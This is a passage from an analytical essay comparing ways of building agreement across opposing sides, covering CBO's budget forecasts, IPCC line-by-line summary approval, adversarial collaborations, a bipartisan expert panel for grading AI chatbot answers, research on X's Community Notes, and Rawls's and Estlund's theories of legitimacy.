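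The office makes no policy recommendations. According to CBO (2026), it sends each cost estimate to the bill's sponsor and to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, and posts it online at about the same time. In 2025, it also published 51 data files and some of its computer code, and answered 37 written questions that members of Congress sent after hearings. Its work on proposals that are not yet public is confidential.

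CBO and the budget committees have also agreed on what the office should not predict. A statute requires its projections to assume that current law continues, and they leave out any change the administration hasn't officially and clearly announced. These assumptions can cause large errors. In January 2025, CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties for the fiscal year, based on the tariffs then in force. The Trump administration raised tariffs from February, and the government collected $195 billion. But without these assumptions, CBO would have to guess what each president would do, and every guess would invite accusations of bias.

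Each year the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compares its projections with the actual results. CBO (2026) did this for fiscal 2025, using projections from June 2024 adjusted for later laws.

| | Error for 2025 | Error without customs duties | Average size of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6% too low | 4% too low | 6% |
| Spending | 2% too low | 2% too low | 3% |
| Deficit | too high by 0.7% of GDP | too high by 0.3% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |

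The deficit was $214 billion smaller than projected, a large error but smaller than usual. For fiscal 2026, CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projected a deficit of $1.853 trillion in February. Halaschak's *Federal deficit rose to $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* (2026) put the deficit at about $2 trillion. That gap can't be compared with the errors in the table until CBO removes the effects of laws passed after the projection.

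RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) uses the same record against the office. It argues that the forecasts are almost always wrong, pointing to a revenue error of $331 billion in 2025. But any forecast of a $5 trillion total will be wrong by some amount. For a referee, the size of the errors and whether they favour one side matter more.

*Scoring the Score Keepers*, a report from the spending watchdog OpenTheBooks, addresses this better. It finds CBO's routine forecasts generally reliable, with revenue estimates too high about as often as too low. But it criticizes CBO's estimates for major laws, citing the Affordable Care Act, the 2009 stimulus and the Inflation Reduction Act. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, quotes the report's charge that CBO has been "wildly incorrect" on ideologically significant initiatives.

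Democrats passed all three of those laws, so the examples can't show whether CBO treats the parties differently. A fair test would compare its errors on every major bill from both parties. Those errors would still be hard to measure, because nobody can observe what the budget would have been without a law, and later decisions by courts and presidents change how the law works.

Administrations of both parties have disputed estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In 2014, the Obama White House disputed its estimate that a $10.10 minimum wage would reduce employment by about 500,000 jobs. In 2025, the Trump White House dismissed its estimate that the Republican tax and spending bill would add trillions of dollars to deficits. Criticism from both parties does not prove that CBO is fair, because an office could make bad mistakes in both directions.

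Comparison with other forecasters is better evidence. CBO (2025) compares its economic forecasts since 1976 with those of the administration and private forecasters. In 2025, it expected the economy to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and by about 1.8% a year after that. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* found these projections similar to those of the Federal Reserve and most outside modellers, while the White House budget office projected about 3% a year. The Federal Reserve and CBO use much the same data, so their agreement isn't fully independent, but neither has the administration's interest in forecasting high growth.

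Once congressional leaders have appointed a director, neither party can stop CBO from publishing an estimate. If CBO worked like Community Notes, a party that disliked an estimate of its own bill could block it. The weak point is the appointment, because a party that leads both chambers could install a loyal director. Opponents may also refuse to believe CBO's estimates.

### Agreeing on each sentence

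Governments have much more control over the climate summaries than parties have over CBO's estimates. Scientists write the full reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and governments accept each one as a whole. The exception is the short Summary for Policymakers, which they approve line by line. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes the process:

1. Governments agree on an outline, which sets the topics.
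2. The authors draft the report and its summary without governments in the room, and governments later send written comments.
3. The authors revise the summary and prepare to defend its most contentious statements.
4. Delegates meet the authors, usually for a week, and go through the summary sentence by sentence.
5. When delegates can't settle a sentence, the chair sends those who disagree to a smaller meeting, which brings new wording back to the full session.
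6. If that fails, the document or the minutes can note the disagreement, or governments can delete the sentence.

A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. The authors must also agree that it is consistent with the full report. Changing the wording without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, so they have an informal veto. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached agreement the next day.

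It seems surprising that any sentence survives approval by the IPCC's 195 member governments. If each government insisted on deleting one sentence in a hundred, independently of the others, a given sentence would have about a 14% chance of surviving (0.99^195).

In practice, the summaries grow after governments first see them. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments first received with the final versions of eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth rounds of reports. Each summary became 17% to 53% longer, and for every 100 words added, between 7 and 47 were deleted. Governments evidently block text less often than the calculation assumes, or they accept new wording instead.

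Most of the editing happens before the delegates meet. Mach and colleagues counted 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The authors had made 598 of them in advance, many to improve clarity or scientific rigour. The 288 made during the session were more often meant to make the text relevant to policy or to add examples.

These results are reassuring, but one of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the 2014 summary. The team also relied on its own knowledge of the negotiations to decide what each revision was for. A longer summary can also be weaker if the extra words are caveats, and De Pryck reports the suggestion that governments insert vague terms and qualifications to weaken the text.

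The exceptions are the summaries on which governments disagreed most. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures and ten panels that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. According to Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, Broome says that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on removing the figures that grouped countries by income. The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary* attributes this to developing countries' fear that the figures would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the cost of climate action.

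Nobody had to show that the figures were wrong. Authors can veto a false sentence, but they have little power to keep a true one in, apart from threatening to resign. Line-by-line approval therefore favors precision over recall, as the bridging rule does on X. IPCC readers can at least find the missing figures in the full report, whereas readers of X never see a withheld note.

People can also agree on the facts and still dispute which ones to include. The 2023 summary often repeated text verbatim from reports that governments had already seen, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), but delegates still had to agree which findings mattered most. Finland tried to add that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Saudi Arabia objected and the line didn't go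 in.

Some unwelcome findings do survive. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed text on the carbon budget, which links warming to the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted. *Changing climate change* describes how the IPCC's authors had heard about the resistance in advance and made sure they could back up each sentence. Governments reportedly approved this part of the summary last. By then it had grown from 145 words to 275, by Mach and colleagues' count.

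Scientists disagree about whether government approval of the summary is worth the material it removes. David Victor, an author of the 2014 report, wanted more insulation from governments. Navroz Dubash and two other authors replied that government approval gives the summary a weight that technical reports lack, and that scientists and officials should talk earlier. National Geographic (2014) quotes Victor calling this "overly optimistic". Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group, argues in the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* that facts and values are entangled in this work, and that better procedures won't separate them. The deleted figures fit this view, because the emissions were a matter of fact but grouping countries by income implied something about who should pay.

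A government can approve a summary without believing it. In 2018, the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated for the record that it did not endorse all the findings. It had agreed to let the text appear, much as a rater on X might call a note helpful while still doubting it.

### Agreeing on a test

Governments approve the IPCC's sentences when they already know which ones will hurt them. In an *adversarial collaboration*, by contrast, researchers who disagree design a study together and, before either side knows the result, commit to publishing it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote an early protocol for this, which Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tried out in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001).

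Their dispute concerned a famous puzzle. People read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller).

Kahneman thought that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than an ordinary one. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error. When asked how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and feminists", some people may count everyone who is either, just as "friends and colleagues" at a party includes friends who aren't colleagues. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear if the wording were changed to "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain. Both expected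 it to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists".

Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Under the protocol, the opponents should state in advance which results would change their minds, and the arbiter records their predictions. Each side may propose one further experiment after seeing the results of the first. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

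Each participant estimated, for only one of the descriptions below, how many of 100 women like Linda fitted it. In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many were high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed dropping that item, and Kahneman proposed adding five and asking people to rank all the items first. The table gives the average estimates.

| Description | One extra item | No extra items | Five extra items |
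|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, all three phrases produced estimates significantly above the figure for bank tellers. Kahneman had correctly predicted this error for "and are", but both he and Hertwig had wrongly predicted that "who are" would not produce it. Without the extra item, only "and" still produced the error, as Hertwig had expected. With five extra items, the error returned for "and are".

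Kahneman and Hertwig never agreed on what the results meant. Kahneman concluded that ambiguous wording could not explain the first and third experiments, and thought that comparing several items encourages people to judge by resemblance. Hertwig thought the extra items distorted the estimates and that ambiguity still explained the second experiment. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that under some conditions people don't judge by resemblance.

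Later work has favoured Kahneman on the wording. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, they found the error with Linda but not with a second character named James, and found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

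Mellers and colleagues presented their method as new. An *Erratum* (2001) conceded that Edwin Locke had used a similar method with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

Researchers have since used the method on openly political questions. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* (Diehl, Revers and colleagues, 2025), two researchers expected students to support cancelling campus talks mainly because they dislike conservative views, while two critics expected them to care about academic standards and harm to vulnerable groups instead. With a fifth researcher as referee, the two sides registered their predictions and then showed 1,003 German students descriptions of invented talks.

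Support for cancelling a talk was 31 percentage points higher when the speaker took a conservative position, though the critics had predicted no difference. Students might have seen the conservative positions as more harmful, so two further studies examined harm directly. Mentioning a specific harm raised support for cancelling by only 4 points, while a conservative position raised it by 20. But when students rated the harm themselves, their ratings accounted for 49% to 66% of the effect of a conservative position, depending on the type of restriction. Diehl and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports both sides. The ratings are the weaker evidence, because students may call a view harmful when they simply dislike it.

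In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Few had abandoned their theory, though many thought they now understood the problem better. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most rated the finished work highly and would do it again. The survey included only people whose projects led to publication or nearly did, so it can't show how many collaborations collapse.

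In an adversarial collaboration, the evidence about who is right comes from the test's result, not from the opponents' agreement to run it. Agreeing beforehand makes it harder for the loser to reject the test as unfair. Adversarial collaboration requires a question that data can answer and opponents who can make a commitment. Two professors can promise to publish a result they dislike, but nobody can commit all Republicans or all Democrats to accepting one.

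The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz first proposed something similar for governments in 1967. Scientists on opposite sides of a public dispute would argue their cases and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from other fields. This "science court" would rule only on the facts and leave the policy to elected officials. In 1976 a US presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea, but the government never set up the court. It would have faced Edenhofer's difficulty, because the two sides would first have had to agree on which parts of their dispute were factual.

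### Expert panels for AI

AI developers could borrow from any of these arrangements. Asking both sides to approve each chatbot answer resembles the IPCC's method, although an IPCC sentence must also match a scientific report. Using a panel of experts that both parties respect would be closer to CBO's.

Forum AI, the company whose tests found errors in many chatbot answers about elections, is trying to build such a panel. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall, who advises the company, says it has assembled a bipartisan team of experts from intelligence, journalism, academic research and foreign policy. They evaluate answers on contested subjects, and Forum uses their judgements to train AI models that can grade many more answers. Hall wants answers to be decisive where the evidence is overwhelming. This standard requires more than equal approval, because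 a grader following it should mark down false balance.

Hall argues that the panel must be independent of both AI companies and the government. In December 2025, the White House budget office set the US government's own standard for AI systems that federal agencies buy, based on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The office was acting under a presidential order against "woke AI", so the opposing party had no part in choosing who would judge the systems.

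Forum also chose its experts itself instead of having Democrats and Republicans choose them. Including experts from both parties doesn't mean that both parties accept them. Hall's article doesn't name the experts or explain what happens when they disagree. If Forum drops the answers on which its Republican and Democratic experts are split, its graders will learn mostly from the easy cases.

The article reports no results for the graders, and the error rate that Forum later published is for the chatbots, not the panel. CBO's critics can check its projections against the Treasury's accounts each autumn, and Forum could offer its critics something comparable. Its experts could grade the same answers without knowing one another's verdicts, and Forum could publish how often the two parties' experts agreed and how often the AI graders matched them on answers that it hadn't used in training. Before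 seeing any chatbot's answer, the experts could also decide which records would settle each factual question, such as the county's vote totals for the Los Angeles ballot rumour.

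## Trust, legitimacy and accuracy

A bipartisan panel that grades AI answers could be right about the facts without persuading anyone. Being accurate, being believed and being legitimate are different goals, and agreement between opponents may achieve one without the others.

An accurate answer matches the facts whether or not anyone accepts it. A false rumour can change what people think as well as a true report can, provided they believe it. A legitimate answer comes from a source or procedure that people have reason to accept even when they think the answer is wrong. Suppose a jury hears the evidence, follows the rules and acquits a guilty man. The verdict is inaccurate, and his neighbours may not believe it, but it still gives them a reason not to lock him up themselves.

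Agreement between two sides is evidence of accuracy only when they would not make the same mistake. Much of the case for bridging therefore depends on whether people believe the answers and see them as legitimate.

### Whether a disliked correction can work

In *Rescuing Counterspeech*, Kenny Peng and James Grimmelmann argue that agreement matters because it makes corrections persuasive. Counterspeech means answering false speech with more speech instead of removing it. Peng and Grimmelmann imagine a false claim and two groups, one inclined to believe it and one inclined to doubt it.

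| Who approves the reply | What the reply probably contains | Effect on the believers |
|---|---|---|
| Believers only | Support for the false claim | Strengthens their belief |
| Doubters only | A correction | None, because they reject it |
| Both groups | A correction that believers find reasonable | Changes some minds |

They conclude that where opinion is polarised, counterspeech can correct misinformation "if and only if it is bridging". If so, a note that both groups like could do more good than a more accurate label that people who believe the misinformation dismiss.

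The "only if" half assumes that people learn nothing from a correction they dislike, and experiments on warning labels contradict this. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts, with or without labels on most of the false ones. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), the labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Distrusting fact-checkers in general is not quite the same as disliking a particular correction, but the model would predict an effect close to zero among these people.

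In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), correct fact-check labels from language models raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones among both liberals and conservatives. In one of the paper's two studies, trust in a false headline fell less when the headline matched the reader's politics.

The model also leaves out undecided people. A correction that committed believers reject may still stop an undecided reader from adopting the same belief.

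The claim's "if" half has better support, since the notes in Twitter's 2022 survey persuaded members of both parties. But a correction has to appear before it can persuade anyone, and Alex Mahadevan complains that the algorithm "basically means there is no fact-checking". Peng and Grimmelmann answer that many notes do pass, even on vaccines, and that bridging is to some degree necessary for a correction to convince believers. The second answer depends on the "only if" half, which the label experiments weaken.

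### Community notes compared with plain flags

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared notes with simpler warnings. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading, aiming for a balance of posts that would appeal to each party. A control group saw only the posts. The other participants saw every misleading post with a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a real community note explaining the problem. They rated their trust in the fact-check and how misleading each post was, on scales converted to run from 0 to 1.

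| Shown with misleading posts | Average trust in it | Rise in "misleading" rating, Biden supporters | Rise in "misleading" rating, Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| Community note | 0.63 | 0.110 | 0.081 |

Both groups of supporters trusted the notes more than the expert flags. The community flag did slightly worse than the expert flag, so participants did not simply prefer ordinary users to experts. They seem to have valued the explanations in the notes. The experiment did not include explanations written by experts.

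Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 0.048 on average, but the gain was smallest where platforms most need it. Trust rose by only 0.023 among Trump supporters judging misleading posts that suited their own side, and there was no clear difference among people who said they relied little on fact-checks. On misleading posts that suited their side, the note still raised Trump supporters' "misleading" ratings by 0.045 more than the expert flag did, so people can evidently learn from a correction without trusting it much more.

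Every note in the experiment had already passed X's bridging rule, so the results show that explanations help, but not that approval from both sides made them more persuasive than explanations without it.

They do allow a rough calculation of how many posts notes must cover to match expert flags. Among Trump supporters, a note had about one and a half times the effect of an expert flag (0.081 against 0.055). If that held on a real platform, notes would have to appear on at least 68% as many misleading posts as expert flags to have the same total effect. This doesn't settle which system does more good, because professional fact-checkers also miss most false posts, but a modest advantage in persuasion cannot make up for a large gap in coverage.

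In a follow-up experiment with 675 people, Drolsbach and colleagues added an explicit warning to the notes, stating that community fact-checkers had judged the post misleading. Trust rose by 0.025 among Trump supporters and fell by 0.026 among Biden supporters. Since Trump supporters trusted the notes less to begin with, a developer who scored each version by how much the less trusting group trusted it would have chosen the blunter one. This suggests that seeking approval doesn't always make text vague. With the warning, participants also became slightly better at telling misleading posts from the rest.

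### What notes do to resharing

Twitter's early test of Community Notes found that users who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. Estimating the effect on a post's total spread is harder, because each repost brings in new readers. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them (16.9%). They compared each of these with a weighted combination of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that the combined history of views, likes, replies and reposts matched the noted post's until its note appeared.

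| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The two columns differ so much because notes come late. When its note appeared, an average post still had about a quarter of its expected reposts to come (11.6 divided by 46.1). If posts with and without notes had been equally popular, the programme would have reduced reposts across the whole sample by only about 2% (16.9% of 11.6%). Some of the posts without notes were presumably accurate, so even a perfect system would not have reduced reposts for all of them.

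Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a different method on 237,677 posts and found a larger effect, with reposts falling by 62.0% after a note appeared. Notes displayed four to eight hours after the post cut later reposts by 68.0%, and those displayed after 20 to 24 hours cut them by 46.1%. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts that received notes took an average of only 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours.

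These studies show that displayed notes slow the spread of misleading posts, but they do not test whether the notes change believers' minds, which the counterspeech model requires. Someone may decline to share a post with a note because sharing it would be embarrassing, and still think the post is true.

### The cost of staying silent

Critics can argue that a rule withholding disputed corrections wastes trust. X displays notes on scams far more often than notes on wars or candidates. Readers may come to trust the notes, but mostly on questions that few readers were likely to get wrong.

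Suppose 100 of a source's 1,000 readers believe a scam and 500 believe a false claim about an election. If 80% of those who believe the scam trust the source enough to change their minds, exposing the scam corrects 80 people. If only 20% of those who believe the election claim trust the source that much, correcting it still does more good, because it corrects 100 people even though the other 400 reject the correction.

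The reply is that unpopular corrections reduce trust in the source. If answering the election claim lowered the source's success on scams from 80% to 60%, the source would lose 20 corrections on every later scam. After more than five such scams, it would have made more corrections overall by staying silent on the election claim. Keith Coleman worries about this kind of loss when correct notes look biased, and Stray and colleagues defend neutral AI answers on similar grounds.

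Which argument is right depends on how much trust a source loses by answering and how long the loss lasts. The experiments above measured reactions during a single study, so they can't show this. A platform could find out by showing a random group of users well-sourced corrections that failed the bridging rule and then, some months later, comparing the group's trust in other notes with everyone else's.

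The absence of a note can also mislead readers. In Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment, people who saw notes on misleading posts rated the posts without notes as less misleading, by 0.032. This did no harm in the experiment, because every post without a note was accurate. On X, a reader who sees no note under the Los Angeles ballot rumour might likewise find it less misleading, even though it is false. The effect may be weaker on a platform where notes are rare, since readers can infer less from a missing note.

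### Public reason and the authority of a procedure

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates carry weight even with members of Congress who dispute them, because of how the office works. This influence is closer to legitimacy than to belief.

Researchers can measure whether people regard a source as legitimate. For example, *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,000 Americans about who should judge misleading content. Philosophers also ask whether people have good reason to accept the source's decisions.

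John Rawls starts from the fact that free people disagree permanently about religion and morality. Even people who reason well reach different conclusions, because evidence is complex, concepts are vague and people's lives differ. Rawls calls these causes the "burdens of judgment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, Rawls holds that citizens should settle constitutional questions and matters of basic justice by appeal to reasons that all reasonable people can accept, a practice known as *public reason*. An *overlapping consensus* exists when people endorse the same political principles from within their different outlooks. A Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of worship, one because faith must be voluntary and the other because no church should have power over unbelievers.

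Rawls's account of agreement resembles bridging, but it concerns principles of justice rather than individual statements. It also relies on idealised people, who offer others fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept the burdens of judgment. The test is whether such people could agree to the principles, not whether actual people approve of them or whether they are true. Rawls writes that the theory "does without the concept of truth".

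Truth matters more to the philosopher David Estlund (2009). In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he objects to giving them power on that basis: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing better does not entitle them to rule, because others may reasonably doubt that they are the experts.

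Fairness alone does not explain democratic authority. A coin flip treats everyone equally, since no one can influence the result, but few people would accept coin flips in place of elections. Estlund concludes that people expect voting to do better than chance. In his account, a democratic procedure has authority because it tends to reach correct decisions, and does so better than any other procedure that all "qualified" points of view can accept. Its decisions can therefore be binding even when they are wrong, as a jury's verdict can.

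Estlund's theory supports the bridging rule less than it may appear to. It requires that qualified people be able to accept the procedure, but they need not approve each result. For example, someone can accept trial by jury and still hate the verdict. The bridging rule, however, lets a group block a note even if it has no complaint about the method.

Estlund also says that a legitimate procedure gives people no especially strong reason to believe its results. That is no problem for a court, because people only have to comply with its verdict. A note only makes a claim. Its legitimacy gives opponents a reason to let it stand beneath a post, but they still need evidence to believe it.

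### When one side denies a well-evidenced fact

Human-caused climate change is the standard test case in this literature. Rawls allows citizens to appeal to the conclusions of science "when not controversial", but *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* objects that he never explains when science counts as uncontroversial. If controversy among the public counts, one side can remove a fact from public justification by denying it. If only controversy among scientists counts, the theory gives scientists an authority that some citizens reject.

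Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, describes the dispute over whether climate deniers are "reasonable". Catriona McKinnon argues that denying the observed warming or its human causes falls outside reasonable disagreement. Tim Fowler replies that reasonableness is mainly a political virtue, and that even someone who believes the Earth is flat can be a law-abiding and engaged citizen. Neil Levy adds that people who reject climate science may reason as well as those who accept it, because both groups defer to sources they trust and those who accept it have been luckier in their sources.

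Bellolio concludes that governments owe such people a justification for the facts behind the laws that coerce them. This is plausible, since two people with the same values can disagree about a law only because they dispute a fact. But a government can justify those facts without needing everyone's agreement. It can publish its evidence, answer objections and then act on the evidence.

A note also doesn't coerce anyone. Public reason mainly concerns the use of state power, and a newspaper may print a true correction that half its readers reject. The demand for wider justification is stronger when a correction does more than inform people, for example when it leads a platform to remove the post.

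Estlund would disqualify some objections, such as those that depend on believing one race should rule another, but a false view can still qualify. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), he defends the example of people who oppose giving educated voters extra votes because they suspect that graduates have hidden biases. These people may be wrong, but their suspicion is not irrational. A Republican's suspicion of professional fact-checkers could qualify on the same grounds, which would support replacing the fact-checkers with a politically mixed procedure. But the same person's objection to a particular vote count would not necessarily qualify after officials from both parties had checked the records.

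Estlund gives no general rule for drawing this line. In *Reply to Commentators* (2009), he answers that people can judge particular cases without one, just as they can recognise some good things without a complete theory of goodness. That may be enough for philosophy, but a platform has to write a rule into its software, and whoever writes it faces Estlund's own question of what gives them the authority to decide.

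X's filter on raters is already a rule of this kind, but it tests only whether raters agree with the outcome, so a large enough bloc of raters who deny a fact can pass it. A platform could instead borrow from adversarial collaboration and ask raters, before an election, which records would settle a dispute over the vote count.
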